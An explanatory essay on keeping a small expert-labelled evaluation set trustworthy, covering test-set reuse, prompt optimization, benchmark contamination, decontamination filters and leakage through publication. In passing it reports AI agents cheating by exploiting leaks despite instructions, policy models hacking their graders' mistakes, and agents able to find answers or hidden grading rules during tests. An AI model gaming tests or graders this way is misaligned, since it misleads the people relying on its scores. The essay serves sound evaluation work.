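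The rule is still useful without the guarantee. Blum and Hardt give a version that sets its own step size, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item difference between the new version and the best one. Suppose two prompts each get 80% of 200 answers right and are both right or both wrong on 92% of them. The step is then about two percentage points, so a new prompt has to win by more than four answers before the rule reports an improvement. In a test with 4,000 hidden labels, this version withstood the majority-vote attack, while the ordinary leaderboard gave a strongly inflated score. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a photo-quality competition, and the rankings barely changed, so withholding small differences did the competitors little harm.

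### How much overfitting large test sets show

The worst cases seem to be rare in practice. The best evidence comes from Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions. Competitors predict labels for a whole test set, but the leaderboard shows only their scores on the public part until the competition closes. Kaggle then reveals their scores on the private part, which serves as a fresh test.

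Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In 33 of the 34 that used plain accuracy, private scores rose almost in step with public ones. Among the top 10% of submissions, which had the most opportunity to adapt, two of the four most popular competitions showed a deviation of about one point, with the public score too high in one and too low in the other. A stricter statistical test found more large gaps than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions, but with test sets this large even a tiny gap counts as significant.

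Results on ImageNet were similar. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and another image benchmark, following the original procedures. According to Mania and colleagues, accuracy generally fell, but the models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites both studies as evidence that reuse was not the problem researchers had feared.

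Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting test-set reuse makes results more reliable at all. They may be right for test sets of tens of thousands of items. Reuse leads to less overfitting when the models are similar and when developers keep only clear improvements, a habit that Blum and Hardt point out is close to running the Ladder algorithm by hand. Both factors also apply to grader development.

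### Why a small expert set is different

The main reason not to extend this reassurance to a trusted set is that such a set has far fewer labels. ImageNet has 50,000 test images, so picking the best of 50 equally good, unrelated versions would inflate an 80% score by 0.4 points, which nobody would notice. With 200 labels, the same choice would inflate the score by 6.4 points.

The few small competitions in the Kaggle data are much less reassuring than the rest. Roelofs and colleagues flagged five of the 34 accuracy competitions as outliers and attributed three of them to very small test sets, with 90, 209 and 400 public items. Their published list shows six competitions with 400 public items or fewer, so half of these were outliers. Only two of the 26 competitions known to be larger were outliers, and in both the organizers had not split the data at random.

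These three outliers don't prove that competitors overfitted. If a model is right 80% of the time, the gap between its accuracy on 90 public items and on 210 private items has a standard error of five points from chance alone. Averaging over a thousand submissions doesn't remove this chance gap, because similar submissions tend to get the same items wrong. With sets this small, a team that sees such a gap can't tell whether it comes from adaptation to the public items or from chance.

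The ImageNet result is also about ranking. A researcher who wants to know which of two classifiers is better can tolerate a fall in accuracy that affects both. A company checking a grader usually needs accurate values for sensitivity and specificity, because it uses them to calculate the corrected pass rate. And ImageNet has many classes, which Mania and colleagues list among the likely protections against overfitting, whereas a grader often has only two possible verdicts.

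Kaggle also never shows competitors which public items they got wrong, whereas prompt writers often read the errors as well as the score.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Reuse can do more harm when developers choose which scores to publish. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by letting visitors submit a prompt, compare two anonymous responses and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these comparisons and found that the organizers had let a few companies test many variants privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 private variants in one month before the release of Llama 4. In a simulation from the paper, choosing the best of ten variants raised the score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, that gain corresponds to winning about 64% of votes against a previously equal opponent.

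Part of any such gain can be real, since one variant may be better than the others. The effect of luck in the private round should also fade as visitors vote on the published model, as long as the organizers don't count the old votes. A trusted set doesn't receive a steady supply of new votes, so an inflated score stays inflated until someone buys more labels. Several of Singh's coauthors work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this.

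"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly recommends publishing every submitted variant's score permanently and limiting how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. The equivalent for a grader is to report how many versions the team scored before choosing one. Without that count, readers wouldn't know to discount an 86% that was the best of 50 scores.

### Automated prompt optimization

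An optimizer can now automate the rewriting by scoring a prompt on labeled examples, having a language model propose a revision, and repeating. It can consult the labels more often in an afternoon than a person would in a month. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) follows such runs for 100 iterations and examines unusually successful prompts. On Web of Lies, a set of logic puzzles, a prompt that in effect banned the answer "unknown" did better than a more factually correct one, because the model was usually wrong when it gave that answer. Such a rule helps only where "unknown" is rarely the right answer. The paper also shows that a gap between training and test scores is hard to interpret on small sets, because one set may happen to be easier. Its training puzzles happened to be easier than the test puzzles, while on another benchmark the training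 examples were harder.

The results for graders are mixed. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) optimized judge prompts on 250 labeled examples and reports an average gain in precision of 3.8% for the best judge. A gain of that size needs to be confirmed on other labels, because picking the best of ten equally good prompts on 250 labels would, at 80% accuracy, show a gain of about four points by chance. The grader in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) had only one adjustable setting, the strength of a correction for the model's preference for certain numbers, but the best value on the development set was still not always the best on the test set.

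The problem appears milder in conventional tuning. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that in about 60% of runs, the search did not end on a worse setting than one it had already found. This finding concerns which setting a search picks, and the winning score can be too high even when the pick is good. None of these results shows how many points an optimizer typically gains by fitting a few hundred expert labels, so a team has to measure that for its own grader. It can score the optimized prompt once on labels the optimizer never used and compare that score with the one on the labels it fitted.

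### A procedure for a few hundred labels

Since neither Thresholdout nor the Ladder offers a useful guarantee at this size, the practical course is to do most of the work on the tuning split and rarely consult the final one. Suppose the company keeps 200 labels in the final split and wants to use the grader only if its true rate of agreement with physicians is at least 80%.

1. Keep a query log. For every score computed on either split, record the date, the version, who asked and what they saw. Each prompt an optimizer tries counts as a query.
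2. Fix the budget before anyone starts. Software should enforce it, because instructions to an automated developer are weak protection. When Prasad and colleagues told AI agents not to exploit leaks and similar shortcuts, the rate of cheating fell only from 60% to 54%.
3. Give coarse feedback. On the tuning split, set aside some labels that developers can score against but not read, and report a new score only when it beats the old best by the Ladder's margin. On the final split, report only pass or fail.
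4. Write down the decision rule before the final test. It should name the frozen version, the pass mark, the number of attempts allowed and what happens if they all fail.
5. Run the test, and stop at the first pass.

The pass mark depends on the number of attempts. The marks below give less than a 5% chance that any grader whose true agreement is 80% or lower will pass, assuming the items are independent.

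| Attempts allowed | Answers the grader must match, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 170 (85%) |
| 5 | 174 (87%) |
| 20 | 176 (88%) |

The pass marks can be this low only because developers stop at the first pass. Until a grader passes, the only result they receive is "fail", so there is only one possible history of results, and the grader they submit on the third attempt doesn't depend on any detail of the labels. The simple rule for versions fixed in advance therefore still applies. It stops applying if developers learn anything more, such as that the second attempt failed by one answer.

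Allowing more attempts makes each one harder to pass. Under the five-attempt rule, a grader with a true accuracy of 90% has about a 93% chance of passing a given attempt, but one with a true accuracy of 85% has only about a 25% chance. A pass also supports only the claim that agreement is above 80%. The passing score is biased upward because the team would have tried again after a lower score. A company that needs an unbiased figure, for instance to correct a pass rate, should allow one attempt and publish the score whatever it is.

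If every attempt fails, developers should read the errors, because they can still learn from the labels. After that, those labels belong to the tuning split. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets so that each one can become validation data after its round of evaluation.

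## Keeping the set out of model training data

Restricting the scores limits what a grader's developers can learn from the final labels. It doesn't stop the prompts, answers and rubrics from entering the policy model's training data, which a different team usually assembles.

### HealthBench as training data

HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, has since become training data for other models. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and for each one physicians wrote criteria that a good reply should meet. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports 262 physicians from 26 specialties. *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025) counts 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation. A grader checks a model's reply against the criteria and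 adds up the points.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) held out 1,000 of the conversations and trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 of the others. They compared six training methods: one had the model imitate expert answers, and the other five used reinforcement learning and differed in the information the grader had when scoring an answer.

| What the model learned from | Score on the 1,000 held-out conversations |
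|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| A grader's overall rating | 23.9% |
| A grader's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a language model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a language model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Gunjal and colleagues remark that in-domain testing, on conversations from the same collection as the training data, amplifies the gains from rubrics. In their in-domain test, the best rubric method beat the plain overall rating by 50% in relative terms (35.9 against 23.9), compared with at most 31% when they trained on a separate collection of 20,000 medical prompts. The weakest rubric method beat ratings against a reference answer by 0.3 points on 1,000 conversations, which is too small a difference to support their claim that it did significantly better.

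Other groups have split the collection differently. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained on 4,000 randomly chosen conversations and tested on the remaining 1,000. Training on one kind of criterion at a time, such as accuracy or completeness, beat training on all of them together by one to three points for models of four sizes. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, and trained on conversations outside it, using the physicians' own criteria and point values. Their method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy score on the Hard subset from 8.8% to 13.0%, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 10.6%.

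### What a split of HealthBench can show

All these splits test whether training on some HealthBench conversations makes a model better at others, and it doesn't always. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, showed GPT-5.1 the physicians' criteria and had it write three answers to each of 3,000 HealthBench questions, then trained a much smaller model on the 9,000 answers. The smaller model's score rose from 41% to about 52% on those 3,000 questions but showed no lasting improvement on 2,000 held-out questions, without which the training would have looked successful.

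Splitting the data by conversation doesn't help when a model learns to exploit its grader's mistakes, because the grader makes the same mistakes on new conversations. Fan and Yoon saw this when they trained a model on HealthBench with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini as the grader. The training reward rose, but scores from three stronger graders on a separate test set fell. To find out why, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted everything the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini 70% of the time. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to grade both training and testing in their main experiments, so some of their gains may come from exploiting the grader's mistakes.

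Because 262 physicians worked on the 5,000 conversations, a random split puts nearly every physician's work on both sides, so a good score may not carry over to other physicians' standards.

Each project also holds out different conversations, and only from the models in its own experiment. About 800 of the 1,000 Hard conversations would fall in Lan and colleagues' random training set, so a Hard score for one of their models would mostly measure performance on conversations it had trained on. If someone trained a new model on the outputs of one model from Lan's project and one from Gunjal's, only about 300 of the 5,000 conversations (0.2 × 0.3, or 6%) would be absent from both projects' training sets. Identifying those 300 would require both projects' lists of held-out conversations.

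Scores on the full collection have the same problem. Lyu and colleagues trained their model on 60% of HealthBench. If its score on the rest stayed near 41%, its score on the whole would be 0.6 × 52% + 0.4 × 41%, or about 48%, which doesn't reflect its performance on either the training questions or new ones.

Training on HealthBench is now common enough that a developer can't assume a model has avoided it. *RubricsTree* (2026) trains and evaluates on the conversations whose criteria a panel of physicians agreed on. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses HealthBench for reinforcement learning. In grader development, *GenRubric* (2026) includes HealthBench questions in the training data for a system that generates grading rubrics. It discards the physicians' criteria and excludes the 300 HealthBench questions reserved for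 evaluation, which keeps its own test uncontaminated, but the other HealthBench questions are no longer held out for that system.

The two papers that supplied the counts of physicians and criteria treat HealthBench as held out because their own training data come from elsewhere. But both start from a model that someone else trained, so HealthBench is held out only if that model wasn't trained on it either.

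### Searching training data for the set

A company that controls its training data can search it for the trusted set and remove any matches, which is called decontamination. A thorough search has four steps.

1. Normalize the text. Convert everything to lower case, remove punctuation and extra spaces, and strip wording that recurs throughout a dataset, such as standard instructions.
2. Match word sequences. List every run of, say, seven consecutive words in a test item, and look for those runs in the training data. Researchers call these runs n-grams. The search is cheap enough to cover everything.
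3. Search by embedding. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each test item, retrieve the training texts whose numbers are closest.
4. Have a language model read each retrieved text beside the test item and judge whether training on it would give an unfair advantage.

If the set has been published with a canary string, a unique code that marks the file, searching for the code will also find complete copies, but not questions copied without it.

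This question from the company's trusted set illustrates how word matching goes wrong: "My father takes warfarin and his knee hurts. Can he take ibuprofen for a few days? Please explain it in simple terms I can understand." After normalization it has 25 words, so it contains 19 runs of seven consecutive words. The table shows what happens if a filter removes every training text that shares at least one of these runs.

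| Training text | Shared runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "My father takes warfarin, and his knee hurts. Can he take ibuprofen for a few days?" | 10 | Rightly removed |
| "My father takes warfarin, and his knee is sore. Can he take ibuprofen for a few days?" | 3 | Rightly removed |
| "Dad is on warfarin. Would a short course of ibuprofen be safe for his sore knee?" | 0 | Wrongly kept |
| "How do vaccines work? Please explain it in simple terms I can understand." | 3 | Wrongly removed |

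The question about Dad means the same as the original but shares no two consecutive words with it. The vaccine question is harmless and matches only because of its stock ending.

Changing the settings doesn't fix this. Requiring 13 consecutive shared words, the length used for GPT-3, lets the vaccine question through, but also the version with the sore knee, whose longest shared run is eight words. Requiring more than three shared runs has the same effect, since each has exactly three. Removing the stock ending in step 1 would let the vaccine question through, but only steps 3 and 4 can find the paraphrase.

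Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this weakness in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. They had a language model reword or translate questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, then mixed the results with unrelated questions and tried several ways of finding them. Matching ten-word sequences found none of the reworded or translated questions. It also produced false positives with the original questions, because unrelated questions can share a standard set of answer options. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on the reworded questions scored about as well on MMLU as GPT-4, then the strongest model.

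Embedding search did much better on English rewordings, but one of the two embedding models missed nearly all the Chinese translations. It was also hard to set the similarity cutoff for flagging a match. On a scale where 1 means identical, 0.8 suited abstract algebra questions but missed reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 flagged many unrelated algebra questions. A medical trusted set would probably raise the same difficulty, because a question about warfarin and cranberry juice is similar to one about warfarin and ibuprofen but doesn't reveal its answer. Yang and colleagues got the most reliable results by having GPT-4 judge the closest matches (step 4).

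### The filter for Nemotron 3.5

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, 2026), a report on two open language models, describes a current filter in unusual detail. The filter follows the four steps above. It extracts the part of each training sample that poses the problem and compares it with every question from 30 benchmarks, using runs of 8 and 13 words as well as embeddings. For each benchmark question, it shortlists the 20 closest samples overall, plus the top two on each measure. It then drops a pair from the shortlist if their embedding similarity is below 0.75 and they share less than half of the question's word runs.

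Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, labels each remaining pair. The table lists the six labels, with invented examples for the warfarin question.

| Label | Counts as contamination | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct copy | Yes | The question itself, perhaps with minor edits |
| Paraphrase | Yes | "Dad is on warfarin. Would a short course of ibuprofen be safe for his sore knee?" |
| Answer leakage | Yes | "Which common painkillers are dangerous with warfarin?" |
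| Method leakage | Yes | "My aunt takes apixaban and her back hurts. Can she take naproxen?" |
| Style overlap | No | "My father takes warfarin. Can he fly next week?" |
| No contamination | No | "How do vaccines work?" |

The judge also rates severity from 0 (harmless to keep) to 4 (must be removed). The filter removes a sample if any of its pairs has one of the four contaminating labels and a severity of at least 3. The severity rating matters most for answer and method leakage, where it is hard to separate leaking a test from teaching the subject. Examples that teach a model not to combine blood thinners with anti-inflammatory painkillers also teach it some medicine, so removing all of them would do harm. In 2023, Yang and colleagues left open whether a mathematics problem with only the numbers changed should count as contamination, and the method leakage label lets the judge count it.

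The filter removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the roughly 23 million used in post-training (the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant). The removed samples matched 1,808 questions from 22 of the 30 benchmarks, including a quarter of the problems in the mathematics test MATH-500. A word search would have missed some of these samples, which were MATH-500 problems translated into Chinese and changed to ask for a slightly different quantity, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator.

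NVIDIA tested the filter on about 14,000 altered copies of questions from two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and GPQA, mixed with 12,763 unaltered questions from similar benchmarks. With thresholds set to avoid flagging any unaltered questions, word matching alone found about a quarter of the altered copies, and embeddings found 61% for Terminal-Bench and 47% for GPQA. The language model judge found 87.5% for Terminal-Bench and 79.1% for GPQA, with one false alarm. Together, the three methods found over 90% of paraphrased questions from each benchmark, but only 79% of translated GPQA questions and 55% of GPQA questions with words deleted at random.

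NVIDIA calls these rates conservative because some copies had changed so much that the original question could no longer be identified from them. But the judge evaluates only shortlisted pairs, so a leaked item that isn't shortlisted stays in the training data.

### Adapting the filter to a trusted set

A filter searches only for the sets on its list. NVIDIA's list of 30 benchmarks doesn't include HealthBench, so the filtered training data could still contain it. A private trusted set won't be on anyone's list unless the company adds it.

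The filter also compares only problem statements, so, as NVIDIA acknowledges, it can't detect contamination through shared answers. This gap matters more for a trusted set than for a mathematics test, because the physicians' verdicts and criteria do the most damage if they leak. The company should search separately for the stored responses and the rubrics, including in the reward model's training data. If it finds a stored response there, it should check whether a verdict came with it.

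The best cutoff is probably lower for a small trusted set. Removing a thousand harmless samples from 23 million barely affects training, whereas missing one copy can spoil an item that a physician spent time labeling. So it may make sense to remove samples with a severity of 2 as well. But a filter aggressive enough to remove every text about warfarin would leave the policy model without knowledge of the drug, and its answers to the trusted questions would then be worse than its answers elsewhere. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes the same trade-off for benchmarks and finds no theoretically optimal way to settle it.

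Running the judge can itself expose the test set. NVIDIA's filter sent its pairs to remote servers, which does little harm when the test questions are already public. A company with a private set should run the judge on its own machines, because using a remote one will create another copy of the questions outside its control.

### What other model reports disclose

Most decontamination statements describe weaker searches. *FLUX* (2026) reports that a search of 62 million documents for overlap with nine benchmarks found 243 overlapping documents, or about four per million, compared with about 900 per million in the Nemotron data. The lower rate doesn't show that the FLUX data is cleaner, because the FLUX search covered pretraining text rather than assistant training data and looked only for shared word sequences. Because of that second limit, the paper's description of the filtered text as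 "contamination-free" is also too strong.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes how such tools can fail. The first version of its filter missed items from one reading test because of an error in preparing the text. It also mishandled another test, whose short questions each refer to a passage. A filter with a bug like this reports few matches, as it would if the data were clean. The company can catch the problem by planting a few copied and reworded items in the training data, checking that the filter finds them, and deleting them before training starts. The items should be invented in the style of the trusted set, so that a failed deletion doesn't leak real ones into training.

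Olmo 3 also removes matches to the training portions of benchmarks, because its developers sometimes evaluate on those portions to get a larger sample. A company that might later test on any part of its labeled collection should likewise search the training data for the whole collection.

The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) reports overlap measured by four methods: exact copies, word sequences, embeddings, and embeddings checked by a language model. This is more informative than a single count, since data with few exact copies may still contain many paraphrases.

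### Entry through synthetic data

A filter is less useful when the set's contents reach the model in another form. Much training data now comes from language models, and a model can reproduce test material without anyone asking it to. Yang and colleagues examined CodeAlpaca, a collection of 20,000 programming exercises written by an OpenAI model, and found reworded versions of 21 of the 164 problems in the programming test HumanEval. The test may have been in the OpenAI model's training data, but coincidence could explain some of the matches. One matching problem is to sum the numbers from 1 to n, a standard beginner's exercise. A detailed question about one patient's drugs and symptoms is much less likely to recur by accident.

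Developers also deliberately use test items as seeds. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) generates new medical rubrics from HealthBench material but excludes every conversation in the Hard subset, which it uses for testing. This keeps copies of Hard items out of training, but the new rubrics may still reward much the same things as HealthBench's, which could raise the Hard score more than it improves medical advice in general. Lyu and colleagues warn that rubrics derived from benchmark seeds can overfit in this way, though they don't measure how much.

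Their own pilot shows how hard such material can be to trace. GPT-5.1 could see the physicians' criteria when it wrote the pilot's 9,000 answers, so the answers reflect much of the criteria's content without necessarily repeating their wording. If someone later published the answers alone, a filter would have neither the questions nor the criteria to match. The more dependable safeguard is to record what went into each synthetic dataset, including seeds, worked examples and reference material, and to search both those inputs and the output for the trusted set.

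### Entry through another model

In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to reproduce the predictions of an existing one (the teacher). NVIDIA trained both Nemotron 3.5 models this way on a trillion tokens (word fragments), with larger Nemotron models as teachers. The filter covered only the data used later, in post-training. If a teacher has trained on a test set, its predictions could pass some of what it learned to the student, and a search of the student's training text might not detect this. There is no evidence that this happened with Nemotron, and the effect may be small unless the student's training text includes related questions.

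A grader can pass on information in a similar way. If a reward model has trained on the trusted labels, every score it gives the policy model reflects them to some extent. Most of that influence is intended, but it becomes a leak if the policy model also trains on the trusted questions. The company should therefore check the training history of a model's teachers and graders, as well as the model's own, before calling a set held out from that model.

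### Entry through experts and vendors

Experts and the vendors who employ them can also carry questions from one project to another. Physicians who write questions for a trusted set may later write training prompts for the same company or a competitor. A physician paid by the hour who has already thought of a good question about warfarin has little reason to invent a different one. A vendor can also sell similar batches to several clients. There seem to be no published figures on how often this happens.

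Public collections at least show how widely prompts circulate. Lyu and colleagues gathered their 7,034 medical examples from Chatbot Arena and from a dataset that drew its prompts from two other collections of user conversations. NVIDIA's filter found prompts from a chat benchmark in several other languages, sometimes with the numbers changed, such as a popular travel puzzle that gave a distance of 50 meters instead of 500. An expert who rewrites an old question from memory would produce similar variants.

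A contract can require new questions and forbid resale, but the company can't easily verify either. It has more control over who does the work, so it can assign each physician to work on either the trusted set or training data, but not both. It can also run the four-step search on every batch of prompts it buys before the batch enters training. When it commissions a new trusted set, it should compare the new questions with everything its current models have trained on.

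## Publishing or sharing the set

A company can search its own training data for the trusted set. Once it publishes the set, it also relies on other developers to search theirs, including whoever trains the base model for its next grader.

### How copies spread

If the company puts its 200 medical answers online with the physicians' labels and criteria, other people will copy them for their own reasons. Each kind of copy tends to keep a different part of the original.

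| Copy | What it tends to keep | What it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Re-upload under another account | Every item and label | The licence and warnings on the original page |
| Code repository for running the test | Prompts and criteria in a new format | Anything in the file's header |
| Paper or blog post | A few complete examples | The canary string |
| Discussion thread | One question and an argument about its label | The name of the dataset |
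| Translation | The meaning of every item | Every word sequence a filter could match |
| Derived dataset | The questions, perhaps altered | The original labels or wording |

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, tested models on 20 public benchmarks and loaded at least three of them (PIQA, BBH and AGIEval) from copies that third parties had re-uploaded. Two more, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, reuse the questions of older tests. The paper also prints several complete test questions with their answers, so a crawler that collects the paper collects those items too. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, note that test items also appear in teaching materials and solution write-ups.

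Deleting the original page stops new copies from that address but doesn't remove existing ones. The company would have to find every other host and persuade each to delete its copy, and it can't search other developers' stored crawls. A web archive from May still contains a page that its owner took down in June, and a developer may train on that archive years later. Models that have already trained on the items also keep what they learned. In an audit of the coding test SWE-bench Verified, quoted by Zheng, Lin and colleagues, OpenAI found that Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce a task and its official fix from the task's ID alone.

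### Base models that reproduce test sets

Qin and colleagues looked for such traces in four public base models, which are pretrained models that nobody has yet turned into assistants. They examined ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base from Baidu, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, Hy3-preview-Base from Tencent and MiMo-V2.5-Base from Xiaomi. The 20 benchmarks cover:

- knowledge and common sense (TriviaQA, HellaSwag, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA, PIQA and WinoGrande)
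- reasoning and reading (MMLU, MMLU-Pro, BBH, DROP and AGIEval)
- programming (HumanEval, HumanEval+, MBPP and MBPP+)
- mathematics (GSM8K and MATH-500)
- science (GPQA and SuperGPQA).

The method relies on a habit of base models, which tend to carry on in whatever format they are given.

1. Show the model three to eight solved examples and then one test question.
2. Switch off the signals that normally end the output, so that the model keeps writing after its answer.
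3. Compare the extra text with the rest of the same test set, leaving out every item that was in the input.
4. Count an item as leaked only if the model wrote the complete question, all its options or its accompanying passage, and the reference answer.

A match can differ from the original in capitals and spacing, but a paraphrase doesn't count. For most programming problems, the model has to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different working program doesn't count either. Such a match is stronger evidence than a model completing a question from its first half, because the input contains no part of the leaked item. After solving one HumanEval problem, ERNIE wrote out the next four in order, including the misspelling "examble" from the original file.

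The table gives the leaked share for some of the benchmarks, followed by the average score on all 20.

| | DeepSeek | Hy3 | MiMo | ERNIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| HellaSwag | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average score | 78.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
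| Average with leaked items marked wrong | 76.5 | 78.6 | 75.0 | 68.6 |

When leaked items earn no credit, ERNIE falls from first place to last and Hy3 rises from third to first. Qin and colleagues conclude that ERNIE's lead disappears, but this is too strong, because marking every leaked item wrong assumes that the model couldn't have solved any of them. This scoring rule lowers ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to 3.7%, even though the model solved all six problems it did not reproduce.

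According to the published figures, ERNIE reproduced 155 of the 448 GPQA questions. It answered 118 of those correctly (76%), but only 147 of the other 293 (50%). The other three models scored between 48% and 51% on the whole test, so ERNIE's advantage on GPQA comes entirely from the questions it reproduced. On OpenBookQA, by contrast, it correctly answered 71 of the 73 questions it did not reproduce. Its accuracy on questions it did not reproduce, averaged over all 20 benchmarks, is about 84%, still about four points above the next model.

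That 84% may be too high as well, because a model can train on an item without reproducing it on demand. Qin and colleagues warn that a zero in their results doesn't mean clean training data. For MMLU, the output limit left room for only a few further questions per run. Strict matching also misses some leaks. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% together with the HumanEval+ reference solutions, which can differ from those in HumanEval. Matching can also overstate leakage. WinoGrande's sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model can write one from the other. All four models "leaked" 13% to 14% of its items, and Qin and colleagues don't count these matches as evidence.

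The study can't show how the items got into the training data, or whether anyone put them there on purpose. Reproducing a test in its original order does suggest that the training data included a copy of the whole file rather than scattered quotations. Four models are too few to establish the trend in the paper's title. Qin and colleagues used 20 benchmarks that all have reference answers, and didn't test labels like those in a trusted set, which are verdicts on particular responses.

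Their smaller study of finished models comes closer to the case of a leaked rubric. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives AI agents computer tasks and grades the results with tests that the agents can't see, much as a grader might use a physician's criteria for a single question. While solving 63 tasks, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden grading rules on nine of them, compared with one for the earlier Kimi K3. When Qin and colleagues prompted the models to list their instructions, the counts were 34 and 6 out of 66. An automatic judge counted the matches, and some may be good guesses, such as the vocal ranges for a harmony exercise, which any textbook on the subject gives. The difference between the two versions is harder to explain by guessing, though a newer model may also guess better.

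Neither Baidu nor Xiaomi appears to have replied publicly. According to IT之家's *百度文心开源发布 ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base 高效基座模型，总参数 280B* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, Baidu trained ERNIE on 33.5 trillion tokens, including filtered web pages and deduplicated code. The report doesn't mention removing test items. It presents the model as a starting point for further training, so a grader built on ERNIE would inherit whatever test material the base model has learned. The company's set of 200 is only slightly larger than HumanEval.

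### What each protection depends on

A standard canary string, the code that marks a published set, has 122 random bits, so a model that outputs it can't have produced it by chance. Pan (2026), in a blog post, relays reports that a GPT-4 base model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both reproduced the string from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. If the reports are right, both models were trained on pages containing the string, though not necessarily the pages with the tasks, because people also quote the string when they discuss it.

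A model that can't produce the string may still have trained on a copy without it. The protection depends on developers filtering for the string and on every copy keeping it. Placing the string in each item, rather than once at the top of the file, makes copies more likely to keep it, but a program that extracts only the prompts and labels will still drop it.

Password protection keeps crawlers out even if the publisher prints the password beside the link, because crawlers don't enter passwords. But anyone who unlocks the questions can post them. Rein and colleagues released GPQA in a password-protected archive, added a canary string, and asked users not to reveal its questions online. ERNIE still reproduced more than a third of the test with its answers, so a readable copy must have reached Baidu's data. The other three models reproduced none of it. The precautions may have helped, or the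 developers of those models may have filtered their data better.

A licence protects a published set only if developers read and obey it and the owner can find out when they don't. A crawler usually collects the text without its terms. Scale AI relied partly on licences to deter training on SWE-bench Pro, a 2025 coding benchmark. It took the public tasks from software under copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a derivative work to share it on the same terms, in the expectation that companies would avoid training on such code. But these licences have no terms about training, and lawyers disagree about whether a trained model is a derivative work. An explicit ban on training would be clearer but just as hard to police.

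Releasing the prompts and responses without the labels lets outsiders run their own graders and submit the verdicts for scoring, as in Kaggle's competitions. The company has to limit the number of submissions, since outsiders can use the scores to infer the labels. It also can't stop another developer from paying physicians to label the same 200 answers, which would produce much the same labels. Training a policy model on the prompts alone can also make its later answers to those questions atypical.

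Hidden answers are becoming more common in public rankings. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks language models, now bases 60% of its index on private test sets or hidden answers. Under the new index, the gap between the top model and the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. IT之家 attributes this to developers losing points they had gained by optimizing for public questions. But the new index also gives more weight to agent tasks, which could also have widened the gap, so the change is weak evidence of leakage.

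The safest form of release is a sample, with the rest of the set kept private. SWE-bench Pro made 731 of its 1,865 tasks public. Other developers can still learn from the sample what kind of item to train on, and write thousands of similar ones. If the company picks its sample at random, it can check for this by comparing a grader's agreement on the public and private items, but it could detect only a large difference. With 50 public and 150 private answers, agreement of 90% on the public items and 80% on the private ones would differ by 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

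### Answers found during the test

An AI system that can search the web during a test can find published labels even if it never trained on them. This applies to policy models and to graders that look up facts before giving a verdict.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of exposure. Applied to a grader checking the warfarin question, they would look like this:

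- Benchmark metadata leakage: the search results include the address of the company's dataset page, but the grader hasn't opened it.
- Question-context leakage: the grader finds the source from which someone wrote the question, such as a patient's post with a doctor's reply below it.
- Explicit answer leakage: the grader opens a page that contains both the question and the physician's verdict, and only has to copy it.

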